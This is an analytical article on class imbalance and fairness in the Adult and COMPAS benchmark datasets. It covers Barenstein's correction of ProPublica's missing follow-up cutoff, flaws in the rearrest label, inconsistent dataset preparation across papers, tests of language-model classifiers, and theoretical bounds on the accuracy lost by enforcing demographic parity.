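| Two-year file | 7,214 |
| After ProPublica's standard filters | 6,172 |
| Without missing charge descriptions | 6,167 |

The third row comes from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), which found that ProPublica had left out the last 756 identification numbers for no apparent reason. The step in the fourth row was supposed to keep only people with two full years of follow-up.

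Responsibly's *Demo* reruns ProPublica's analysis with the standard filters. These remove people whose charge or arrest is dated more than 30 days from the COMPAS assessment, since that charge probably did not lead to the assessment. They also remove ordinary traffic offences, people with no case record and people with no valid score. Nearly all of the 1,042 people removed are excluded by the 30-day rule, because the two-year file contains only two traffic cases and already leaves out people without a case record or valid score. Of the 1,042, 442 (42 percent) had a new arrest, which is close to the rate in the whole file, so the filters raise the share of people rearrested only from 45.1 to 45.5 percent.

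Five of the remaining 6,172 people have no charge description. Kobayashi and Nakao's version probably leaves them out, since it has 6,167 people, with the same 2,809 rearrests and five fewer people who were not rearrested.

The racial breakdown of the 6,172, using Responsibly's counts, is as follows.

| Group | People | Share of people | Rearrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 51.4% | 52.3% |
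| White | 2,103 | 34.1% | 39.1% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 8.2% | 37.1% |
| Other | 343 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.5% | 8 people |
| Native American | 11 | 0.2% | 5 people |

The base-rate gap between racial groups depends on how a researcher defines the groups. Comparing black with white defendants gives a gap of 13.2 percentage points but excludes the 894 people who are neither. Comparing white defendants with everyone else keeps the whole sample but shrinks the gap to 9.7 points, because the Hispanic and "other" groups have slightly lower rates than white defendants. Two papers that report COMPAS results "by race" may therefore start from gaps of different sizes.

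The confusion matrices by sex in Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) imply that about 47 percent of men and 36 percent of women in the two-year file of 7,214 defendants had a new arrest. This gap is about as wide as the one between black and white defendants, but the filtered sample has only 1,175 women, compared with 2,103 white defendants.

### The missing cutoff

ProPublica's criminal records end on April 1, 2016. Anyone assessed after April 1, 2014 was therefore followed for less than two years and does not belong in a two-year file. Barenstein, an economist, found the problem by plotting the number of defendants by assessment date, separately for the two labels. Assessment dates for people without a new arrest end at April 1, 2014, as they should, but those for people with a new arrest continue until the end of December.

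The file includes people who had spent at least two years out of custody and anyone who was arrested again within two years, however recent the assessment. For example, a person assessed in September 2014 and arrested again in January 2015 is included with a rearrest label. A person assessed the same month with no new arrest through March 2016 is left out, because that is only about 18 months of follow-up. The rearrest rate in the file is therefore 100 percent among people assessed in the last two quarters of 2014.

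ProPublica's two-year file includes 998 people who were screened too late to be followed for two years and were kept only because they had been rearrested. Barenstein dropped them, which left 6,216 defendants, of whom 2,253 had a new arrest within two years. This lowers the rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. ProPublica's file therefore contains 44 percent more two-year rearrests than it should.

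Other calculations give two-year rearrest rates close to the corrected 37 percent. An earlier cutoff of January 15, 2014, which allows for time that defendants spent in custody for the original offence, gives 36.3 percent. The quarterly rates before April 2014 all lie between 35.2 and 38.4 percent. Barenstein also ran a survival analysis, which needs no cutoff because it uses each person's record for as long as it lasts. For the 10,331 people in the data before the faulty step, it estimated a two-year rearrest rate of 34 percent, compared with 46 percent in ProPublica's two-year file.

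The usual sample of 6,172 comes from the same file and has the same error, but Barenstein corrected only the larger version. If late assessments make up the same share of rearrests in both versions, dropping them would lower the rearrest rate in the usual sample from 45.5 percent to roughly 37 percent.

The near balance of COMPAS is therefore partly due to a processing error. The corrected data have 1.76 people without a new arrest for each person with one, instead of 1.22, which places COMPAS about halfway between Adult and an even split. When the favourable label is coded as positive, π rises from 54.9 to 63.8 percent, and COMPAS is imbalanced in the opposite direction to Adult, where the favourable label is the less common one.

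The error also leaks the label. A classifier with access to the assessment date, or to a nearby date such as the day of the jail booking, can learn that everyone in the dataset assessed after April 2014 is a reoffender. This would raise its measured accuracy without making it better at predicting reoffending.

### What the correction changes

Barenstein recalculated ProPublica's results for the COMPAS scores on the corrected file. In the next table, rearrest is the positive label and a medium or high score is the positive prediction. Balanced accuracy, F1 and the results for the constant prediction are calculated from his counts.

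| Measure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate π | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| True positive rate | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of always predicting no rearrest | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| Precision | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it depends only on people without a new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The true positive rate stayed the same only because the 998 surplus people were about as likely as the other reoffenders to have a medium or high score (62 percent compared with 63 percent). Precision falls by 9 points because the correction removes true positives but no false positives.

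The COMPAS scores are about as accurate on the corrected file as on ProPublica's, but their margin over the constant prediction falls from more than 10 percentage points to 2. Someone who judged the tool by this margin would call it moderately useful on ProPublica's file and nearly useless on the corrected one, although its error rates are the same on both. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it stays 15 points above its baseline of 50 percent.

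Barenstein also gives the counts for black and white defendants, and the gaps below are calculated from these counts. A positive prediction is bad for the defendant here, so a positive demographic parity gap disadvantages black defendants.

| Black minus white, in points | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate gap | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Demographic parity gap | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 19.7 | 20.9 |
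| Gap in false positive rates | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Precision gap | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy gap | −3.2 | −6.5 |

The correction lowers the base rate by about 9 points in both groups, from 51.4 to 42.8 percent for black defendants and from 39.4 to 30.2 percent for white defendants, so the gap between them is almost unchanged. Black defendants make up 60 percent of the two groups combined both before and after the correction. The correction therefore changes little other than π, unlike moving Adult's income threshold. The demographic parity gap and the gaps in error rates barely change.

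The accuracy gap doubles because accuracy is a weighted average of the scores' accuracy for people with and without a new arrest. Among black defendants, the scores are right more often about people with a new arrest (72 percent) than about people without one (55 percent), so fewer rearrests lower the overall accuracy for this group. The pattern is reversed for white defendants (51 and 77 percent in the corrected file), so the accuracy for them rises.

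The discussion so far concerns predictions that Northpointe's software made before ProPublica compiled its data. A classifier trained on the corrected file would have fewer examples of rearrest to learn from and might predict fewer rearrests, which could change its error rates and the gaps between them. Running the same mitigation methods on the original and corrected files would be a much cleaner test of the effect of the class ratio than comparing COMPAS with Adult, though π differs by only 9 points between the two files.

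### The dispute over base rates

Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. According to ProPublica's summary, the company argued that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for black and white defendants. Among defendants with a medium or high score in the two-year file, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. Northpointe also argued that ProPublica's error rates were misleading because they ignored the higher overall rate of new arrests among black defendants. Both sides calculated the main figures correctly. Researchers later proved that an imperfect classifier cannot equalise precision and both error rates across groups whose base rates differ.

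ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the argument about base rates in two ways. First, it reported a regression in which black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjustment for later rearrest, prior crimes, age and sex. Second, it compared likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which do not depend on the base rate. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, which ProPublica took to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one.

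That reading contradicts ProPublica's own table, which gives 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for black defendants. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a higher score multiplies the odds of rearrest, and the two groups start from different odds. These are 1.06 for black defendants (1,901 with a new arrest, 1,795 without) and 0.65 for white defendants. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratios gives 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70 for black defendants and 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45 for white defendants, or 63 and 59 percent. The score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders better among white defendants, but black defendants' higher starting odds more than offset this.

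Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe noticed the missing cutoff, and Barenstein points out that Northpointe's critique used the same faulty files. The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, so ProPublica's best-known finding stands. It is somewhat awkward for Northpointe, whose defence relied on precision and accuracy being similar between Black and white defendants. The precision gap grows by only 2 points, which is too little to support a conclusion with samples of this size, but the accuracy gap is harder to dismiss.

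### Rearrest as a substitute for reoffence

Dropping 998 rows fixes the cutoff, but the label has a larger defect that has no such fix. It records arrests, although the task is supposedly to predict crimes. This is the first objection to using COMPAS as a benchmark in *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Much crime never leads to an arrest, and whether it does depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. Bao, Zhou and colleagues cite research by Fogliato and colleagues, which found that the chance of arrest varies with race even for violent crime, often thought to be free of this problem.

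Differences in policing could account for the whole gap in rearrest rates between black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file. As a hypothetical example, if 60 percent of each group committed a new offence, and police arrested 85 percent of the black reoffenders and 65 percent of the white ones, the rearrest rates would be 51 and 39 percent, as they are in the file. The file is equally consistent with police catching the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and nothing in the dataset shows which assumption is correct. The true class ratio is also uncertain, since the overall reoffending rate in the example is 60 percent, higher than either group's rearrest rate.

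This creates a problem for fairness mitigation that better algorithms cannot remove. A method that equalises true positive rates on COMPAS equalises them among people whom police arrested. Bao and colleagues cite Wang, Liu and Levy, who found that when label errors differ between groups, enforcing fairness on those labels can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair when judged by the true labels. A loss of accuracy on COMPAS is a loss in predicting arrests, and the same method might have become better or worse at predicting crime.

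Like the label, the features that record prior arrests and convictions reflect past policing as well as offending, so a long record may indicate frequent offending in one neighbourhood and frequent patrols in another. According to Bao and colleagues, adding surveys in which people report their own offences improves the measurement of offending, but ProPublica had no such data.

Geography and custody also distort the label. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* notes that the charges come from Broward County alone, so a defendant who moved away and offended elsewhere is recorded as not having reoffended. Defendants in jail also have little opportunity to reoffend. ProPublica allowed for this by including people without a new arrest only if they had spent two years outside custody, but it did not apply this requirement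 to people who were rearrested. Barenstein estimates that fewer than 2 percent of reoffenders committed the new offence while in custody, and that removing them would lower the rearrest rate by less than one percentage point. The bigger problem is that judges decide who is released, and outcomes can be observed only for people who are free. If judges detain black and white defendants at different rates, the groups in the data are not comparable samples of those who were arrested.

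### Race in the records

The racial categories come from the sheriff's office: black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other. Because "Hispanic" is treated as a race, a person who is both black and Hispanic has to be put in one group or the other. There is no category for Pacific Islanders. Adult's respondents reported their own race, but Criminal Justice Datasheets could not establish whether COMPAS defendants did so or an officer decided. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice data in which officers recorded the same person's race inconsistently for every group except people recorded as black.

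Such errors make comparisons between groups less reliable. If some Hispanic defendants are recorded as white, the "white" base rate is an average over both groups, and a method that closes the measured gap may leave another gap in place. The recorded base rates are 37 percent for Hispanic defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so the effect on the base rate is probably small here, though the effect on error rates could be larger.

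### The benchmark and the courts

Fairer predictions may not lead to fairer detention. A benchmark experiment ends with a yes or no for each defendant, but in court the score is one piece of information for a judge, who may ignore it. Bao and colleagues report that many judges do, even where the stated aim is to reduce the jail population, and that some studies find judges depart from the recommendation more often for black defendants than for white ones. Local authorities also decide which scores lead to which recommendation. Across different risk tools, "high risk" can mean a predicted chance of rearrest anywhere from 10 to 42 percent.

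The COMPAS label's two-year period also fits pretrial release decisions poorly. A judge making such a decision is concerned with the time until the case closes, but the label includes arrests after that point.

Researchers who forget that the data come from the courts can make obvious mistakes. While reviewing submissions to leading machine learning conferences, one of the paper's authors several times found experiments that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, only because rearrest was the "positive" label in the file.

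Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic example for a new fairness method, and recommend well-designed simulations when the real-world setting is irrelevant. They do not object to research on criminal justice data by people who study its context, ideally with specialists in the field. Their strongest arguments concern claims about courts and crime. A flawed label can still be used to study a narrower question, such as how an algorithm responds to a given class ratio, if the conclusions are only about the algorithm.

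Researchers who accept the criticism can still have reasons to use COMPAS. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between fairness criteria, acknowledges the objections but reports results on COMPAS because the method it improves on had been tested there. It presents these results "only as a technical comparison" and warns that the data has no reliable ground truth.

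## How researchers use the two datasets

Adult and COMPAS are still the usual test data for fairness methods, despite their defects. Papers that use them differ in which rows they keep, which groups they compare and which label they call positive, and many do not report these choices. On COMPAS, such choices alone can change the share of positives from 55 percent to 16 percent.

### How common the datasets are

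*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* covers 558 fairness papers published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven large conferences and more than twenty workshops. Together, the papers used 226 datasets. Adult appears in 118 papers and COMPAS in 81, compared with 35 for German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s. More than 100 of the datasets appear in only one paper.

Those 558 papers include research on images, text and search engines, where a census table would be of little use. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, applied the same selection criteria but kept only the 142 papers that test fair classification on tabular data. Of these, 84 (59 percent) use Adult and 69 (49 percent) use COMPAS. They also checked fairness papers from two conferences in 2023. Adult was still the most used, with 13 uses, but the census tasks that Ding and colleagues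 built to replace it had 10, and COMPAS had 8.

Le Quy and colleagues found 15 public tabular datasets that at least three fairness papers had used, counting two versions of COMPAS separately, and they give a class ratio for 13. Adult is fairly typical, with 3.03 people with the more common label for each one with the rarer label, compared with a median of 3.13. COMPAS is unusually balanced, with a ratio of 1.20. Only two other datasets have a ratio below 2, a Dutch census and a set of 118 promotion decisions.

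### Which groups researchers compare

Most experiments compare people by race or sex. Simson and colleagues listed the characteristics that anti-discrimination laws and human rights charters protect, and looked for them in their collection of 36 datasets. None of the datasets records religion. Three record a disability or health condition, but no paper uses it as a protected attribute.

COMPAS has six racial categories, and researchers rarely keep them all. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 of the 69 COMPAS papers treat race. Thirty-eight drop some groups, 20 merge groups, and one keeps the data as it is. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remain. The smallest groups have too few people for a meaningful error rate, which is one practical reason to drop or merge them, but many papers also drop the 509 Hispanic defendants.

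Dropping racial groups changes the base-rate gap and also slightly changes the class ratio. In the usual sample, dropping everyone who is neither black nor white raises the share of people rearrested from 45.5 to 47.0 percent. Merging groups doesn't change this share, because everyone stays in the sample.

### What papers leave out

Simson and colleagues examined 262 experiments that predict a label, counting each pairing of a paper with a dataset as one experiment. In 41 of them (16 percent), neither the paper nor its code gave enough information to identify the label, and in 23 (9 percent) the protected attribute was unclear. For half of the experiments, a reader would have to guess the input features or could not work them out at all. Only 39 percent of all experiments came with source code for the analysis.

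Three recent papers show how much the data can vary even when researchers describe it. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets users weigh eight fairness measures against one another. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with conventional classifiers. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tests fairness methods on artificial data that protects people's privacy. The table compares their versions with those of Le Quy and colleagues.

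| Dataset | Source | People | Protected attribute | Positive label | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Le Quy and colleagues | 45,222 | sex, race, age | high income | 24.8% |
| Adult | Rahman and colleagues | 48,842 | sex | high income | 23.9% |
| Adult | Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 47,621 | sex | high income | 24.2% |
| COMPAS | Le Quy and colleagues | 6,172 | race, sex | rearrest | 45.5% |
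| COMPAS, violent | Le Quy and colleagues | 4,020 | race, sex | violent rearrest | 16.2% |
| COMPAS | Li and colleagues | 6,172 | race, sex | no rearrest | 54.5% |
| COMPAS | Rahman and colleagues | 7,214 | race | rearrest | 45.1% |
| COMPAS | Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 5,050 | race | not stated | unknown |

Only Le Quy and colleagues state the class ratio as a number. Rahman and colleagues show it in a chart, and the other percentages follow from the known label counts.

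Cleaning hardly changes the class ratio of Adult, but the ratio of COMPAS depends far more on the researcher's choices. ProPublica's release includes a second label for violent offences, and researchers who predict that label use data more imbalanced than Adult. Researchers can also set the ratio deliberately. For a third dataset, the 2018 census responses from Utah, Angelozzi and Arcolezi set the income threshold at the median, about $38,000, which makes the two labels equally common.

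Checking row counts can also uncover mistakes. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report removing every incomplete row from Adult, which should leave 45,222 rows, but they have 47,621. Adult has 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows, and 1,221 of the test rows are incomplete. Removing only those leaves exactly 47,621, so the software probably failed to recognise the missing values in the training data. The error barely changes π. Their count of 5,050 COMPAS defendants is harder to explain. They kept only black and white defendants with complete data, but ProPublica's usual sample has 5,278 black and white defendants, and the unfiltered file has more than 6,000.

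The accuracy figures for COMPAS show a more serious discrepancy. Without any fairness method, the conventional classifiers of Li and colleagues classify 64.6 percent of defendants correctly, while the small neural network of Rahman and colleagues classifies 96.6 percent correctly. People's behaviour over two years is not that predictable, so the network's inputs most likely include some of the columns in ProPublica's file that describe the new offence. Rahman and colleagues report fairness settings that lower accuracy on COMPAS by 0.5 to 3.7 points, but if the inputs reveal the outcome, these figures are of little use for judging a classifier that has to predict it.

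### Do these choices change the results?

Simson and colleagues tested this on Bank Marketing, a dataset of phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell savings deposits. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways. The researchers recreated all seven versions, trained 13 models on each, and ranked the models by F1 and by their violation of equalized odds. The average rank correlation between versions was 0.75 for F1 and 0.04 for equalized odds, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. A researcher's choice of the fairest model would therefore have depended largely on which version they used.

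Rankings by demographic parity gap were more stable. Simson and colleagues explain that a selection rate uses everyone in the test set, while a true positive rate uses only people with the positive label, who make up about 12 percent of Bank Marketing. The explanation is plausible, but this kind of noise depends on the number of positives, and their share matters only because it affects that number. Bank Marketing has about 5,300 positives among its 45,211 people. COMPAS has about 2,800 people with one label and 3,400 with the other, so its error rates may be no more stable than Bank Marketing's, despite the balanced labels.

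### Language models on Adult and COMPAS

Li and colleagues turned each row into a sentence and asked a language model, mainly GPT-4o-mini, to predict the label. They tested eight ways of choosing or altering the 16 labelled examples in the prompt to make predictions fairer. They compared these with eight established fairness methods applied to four kinds of conventional classifier. Averaged over all tasks, the conventional methods had 11.1 percent higher accuracy and smaller disparities.

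The paper does not state the class ratios, but it reports accuracy along with precision, recall and F1, each averaged over the two labels. Recall averaged over both labels is the same as balanced accuracy, so its tables show how far the choice of score matters. These are some of the results for Adult when the protected attribute is sex:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
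| Conventional, no fairness method | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Conventional, reject option classification | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 83.3% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 77.7% | 79.6% |

GPT-4o-mini's plain accuracy is 8 points lower than that of the conventional classifiers and barely higher than the score from predicting a low income for everyone, but its balanced accuracy is level with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash has lower plain accuracy than GPT-5 but higher balanced accuracy. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers testing newer ones would still have to decide which score to trust. The overall conclusion of Li and colleagues also holds for balanced accuracy, though by a smaller margin. On this task, the eight conventional fairness methods average 4.9 points more plain accuracy than the eight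 prompting methods, and 3.6 points more balanced accuracy.

Reject option classification changes predictions close to the decision threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, it lowers accuracy by 7.3 points but raises balanced accuracy by 1.3 points. Together, these scores imply that the true positive rate rises from about 61 to 79 percent and the true negative rate falls from about 93 to 77 percent. Accuracy drops because most people in Adult have a low income, so the true negative rate affects it more. On COMPAS, also with sex as the protected attribute, the method changes neither score by more than 0.2 points.

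Li and colleagues also found that earlier studies of language models had used test sets with equal numbers of each group and label. To see whether this mattered, they tested the prompting methods on 512 people from Adult balanced this way and on 512 drawn at random. The average demographic parity gap was 138 percent larger on the random sample, and the equal opportunity gap was 50 percent larger.

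The balanced sample changes π to one half, but it also gives men and women the same base rate, which by itself tends to shrink the demographic parity gap. Neither change should affect the equal opportunity gap, so noise may explain why it differs. A random sample of 512 contains only about 19 women with a high income, compared with 128 in the balanced sample. Because the paper reports absolute gaps, random errors increase the average gap.

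### Foundation models and private synthetic data

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many artificial tables. It can then predict labels in a new table from some labelled rows, without further training. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to hide the protected attribute. Their main tests use 120 tasks from the newer census data. Adult and COMPAS appear only in a supplementary set of 12 tasks, three of which use Adult (one each for sex, race and age) and one COMPAS.

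Kenfack and colleagues do not give sizes or class ratios when they describe these datasets, and their main results are averages over all 12 tasks. Average accuracy is hard to interpret because the accuracy of a constant guess varies so much between datasets. In Law School, another of the datasets, predicting that everyone passes the bar exam is right about 89 percent of the time, while the best constant guess on COMPAS is right 54.5 percent of the time. The paper also reports the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, which does not depend on the class ratio. One version of their model has the same AUC as a standard set of boosted trees (0.803), but its accuracy is 2.8 points lower (75.2 against 78.0 percent). So the model ranks people equally well but loses accuracy when it turns the ranking into yes-or-no predictions.

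Angelozzi and Arcolezi work with *differentially private* synthetic data, which are artificial records made with enough random noise that no single person's data has much influence on the result. They tested eight fairness methods at 12 levels of privacy, repeating each experiment 20 times. Methods that correct finished predictions generally offered the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, as measured by the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps. They report accuracy and F1, and recommend F1 as a complement when classes are imbalanced, but their descriptions of Adult and COMPAS don't include the degree of imbalance. On COMPAS, the re-encoding method LFR sometimes produced data with only one label, which made training fail even though the original labels are balanced.

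### The case for continued use

Researchers keep using these datasets partly out of habit. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* traces their status to their use in early and influential work, which gave later researchers an incentive to test new methods on the same data. The review also describes some merits. Both datasets record real human outcomes and protected attributes, with base rates that differ between groups, and a researcher who uses a standard dataset cannot have invented it to suit a new method. They are also free to download and small enough for experiments that need thousands of training runs or a paid language model query for each person.

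Critics such as Bao and colleagues object mainly to using the datasets to draw conclusions about the real world, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* also advises scepticism towards such conclusions. Researchers could still use the data to compare algorithms, but the evidence on undocumented processing weakens the case for that too. Accuracy figures for "COMPAS" in two different papers may be based on different defendants, labels and inputs. Comparisons are safe within one paper, or between papers that share their code for preparing the data.

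Simson and colleagues ask researchers to publish that code and to state the dataset version, processing steps, label, features and protected attributes. They do not ask for the class ratio, which researchers could report in one more line.

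## What theory says about the accuracy cost

Published accuracy figures for Adult and COMPAS are hard to compare across papers, but some limits on the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness follow from arithmetic alone, so they hold for every algorithm and every version of the data. Only some of these limits depend on the overall base rate π, which affects plain accuracy, balanced accuracy and recall differently.

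### A bound from the base-rate gap

Any classifier that satisfies demographic parity makes a minimum number of errors when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier selects the same share of group A and group B, then

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ base-rate gap

The proof takes three steps.

1. In any group, the selection rate minus the base rate equals the share of people who are false positives minus the share who are false negatives. Each false positive adds one person to those selected, and each false negative removes one.
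2. The error rate is the sum of these two shares, and the sum of two numbers that are not negative is at least as large as the difference between them. The error rate is therefore at least the distance between the selection rate and the base rate.
3. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate. Wherever it lies, its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates.

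In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, the base rates are 31.0 percent for men and 11.3 percent for women, a gap of 19.7 points. Suppose a classifier had access to everyone's true income and selected exactly the 31.0 percent of men with high incomes. To satisfy demographic parity, it would also have to select 31.0 percent of women, so 19.7 percent of women would get a wrong prediction. A selection rate between 11.3 and 31.0 percent would shift some of the error from women to men without reducing the sum of the two groups' error rates. A classifier with perfect information can therefore reach the bound exactly, so base rates alone cannot give a stricter one.

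If a classifier only comes close to demographic parity, the bound falls by the size of the remaining gap:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap

Neither formula contains π, but π limits how large the base-rate gap can be. With two groups of equal size, the gap is at most 2π, or 2(1 − π) if positives are the majority. This limit would be 49 percentage points for Adult and 93 for COMPAS. With Adult's actual group sizes, the gap in men's favour could reach 37 points if no woman had a high income.

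Neither dataset is near its limit, and the imbalanced one has the wider gap. For COMPAS, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, give rearrest rates of 52.9 percent for black defendants and 40.0 percent for white ones, a gap of 12.9 points. (Their "white" group probably includes everyone who is not black, since black defendants make up 51.4 percent of their data, as they do in the full sample of 6,172.)

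The bound weights both groups equally, whereas plain accuracy weights them by size. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can therefore be small even if a small group has a high error rate. A classifier with perfect information would lose the least accuracy by making all its errors in the smaller group, and its loss would be that group's share times the base-rate gap. This is 0.327 × 19.7 = 6.4 points on Adult and 0.486 × 12.9 = 6.3 points on COMPAS. Adult has a wider gap but a smaller minority group, so the two datasets have nearly the same minimum loss despite their different class ratios.

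### How much slack real classifiers leave

Real classifiers make many errors before anyone tries to make them fairer, and these errors count towards the bound. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult, first normally and then with adversarial debiasing. They varied the weight on the adversary, the model trained to predict people's sex. In the table, the lower bound is the base-rate gap minus the network's demographic parity gap, and all figures are in percentage points.

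| Weight on the adversary | Demographic parity gap | Lower bound on the error sum | Actual error sum | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 20.1 |

The ordinary network's error sum of 27.5 points was higher than the 19.7 points that full demographic parity requires, so the bound doesn't imply that this network had to lose any accuracy. Raising the weight from none to 5 increased the bound by almost 16 points but the error sum by only 2. Raising it from 5 to 50 hardly changed the bound or the demographic parity gap, yet the overall error rose by 3.5 points, about four times as much as in all the previous steps together. Most of the loss at the highest weight came from the training method, since the network with a weight of 5 was almost as fair.

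The gap between the bound and the observed error is even larger on COMPAS. The conventional classifiers that Li and colleagues tested misclassify about 35 percent of defendants, so the error rates of the two groups add up to roughly 70 points, compared with a bound of 12.9.

A bound on errors can rule out a perfect classifier, but it is little help in estimating how much accuracy an imperfect one must lose, because the loss depends on which predictions change.

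### The cost of changing one prediction

Let η (eta) be the probability that a person with given features has the positive label. If 70 percent of the people with a certain age, education and occupation have a high income, η is 0.70 for each of them. Predicting a high income for such a person is right with probability η, and predicting a low income is right with probability 1 − η. The most accurate classifier predicts the likelier label, which means that it selects everyone whose η is above ½. Researchers call it the *Bayes-optimal* classifier. Changing its prediction for one person lowers the expected number of correct predictions by

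|η − (1 − η)| = |2η − 1|

For someone with η = 0.70, the change lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.40. The reduction is 0.90 at η = 0.95 and zero at η = 0.50. A fairness method's total loss in accuracy is the sum of these reductions over everyone whose prediction changes, divided by the number of people in the dataset. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved a more general form of this result, in which a user can also treat one kind of error as worse than the other.

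The accuracy lost by meeting a fairness limit therefore depends heavily on how many people have an η near ½. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) notes that fairness does not reduce accuracy in the extreme case, where so many people have an η of exactly ½ that a classifier can meet the limit by changing only their predictions.

The class ratio affects these accuracy costs indirectly, because the average of η over the whole dataset is π. Reversing every prediction turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a, so the average cost of changing a randomly chosen prediction is 2a − 1. Li and colleagues measured accuracies for conventional classifiers of 84.9 percent on Adult and 64.6 percent on COMPAS, which give average costs of 0.70 and 0.29. Part of the difference comes from class imbalance. Always predicting a low income is right about 75 percent of the time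 on Adult, so the average cost is at least 0.50 for any classifier at least that accurate. On COMPAS the corresponding minimum is only 0.09.

A method that changes predictions more or less at random will therefore lose more than twice as much accuracy on Adult as on COMPAS for the same share of changed predictions. A careful method starts with the predictions that lose the least accuracy when changed, which are those for people whose probability of a positive label is near ½. Two datasets can have the same π even if one has thousands of such people and the other has none.

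Demographic parity also need not reduce accuracy below that of the constant guess. With the accuracies above, the total loss therefore need not exceed about 10 points on either dataset.

### Different thresholds for different groups

The cheapest way to reach demographic parity, if the classifier may use the protected attribute, is to raise the threshold for the group with the higher selection rate and lower it for the other group. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives this rule and finds that the size of each shift depends on the size of the group. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), the thresholds appear in a form that simplifies to

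threshold for A = ½ + t / (2 × share of A)

threshold for B = ½ − t / (2 × share of B)

where A is the group with the higher selection rate, and t is the smallest number that brings the demographic parity gap within the chosen limit.

The smaller group's threshold moves further because each changed prediction has a larger effect on its selection rate. Women make up about a third of Adult, so selecting one more woman closes about twice as much of the gap as rejecting one man, and justifies losing about twice as much accuracy. If the threshold for men rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the threshold for women should fall to about 0.40. When COMPAS is split into black defendants and everyone else, the two groups are almost equal in size, so their thresholds should move by similar amounts.

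These formulas contain the group shares but not π. Other fairness criteria have similar rules. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues showed that equal opportunity also leads to a separate threshold for each group. Menon and Williamson's formula for equal opportunity does include π, but π only divides the number that sets how strongly to enforce fairness. The user tunes that number until the gap is small enough, so a different π only leads to a different setting.

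Without access to the protected attribute, a classifier cannot apply group thresholds directly. At best, it can adjust each person's threshold according to how likely that person is to belong to each group, judging by the other features. Menon and Williamson conclude that the loss of accuracy then depends on how closely the features that predict the label also predict the group. In their example, a feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to the protected group when x is above some value t. When t is 0, the group and the label coincide, and demographic parity greatly reduces accuracy. As t rises, the loss shrinks. The share of positive labels, π, stays at one half, so it does not contribute to this change, although the group does shrink as t rises.

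In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) extended the thresholds to several protected attributes at once and tested them on both datasets. Hiding the protected attributes from the classifier worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness more on COMPAS than on Adult. They suggest this is because COMPAS is too small to estimate the probabilities well.

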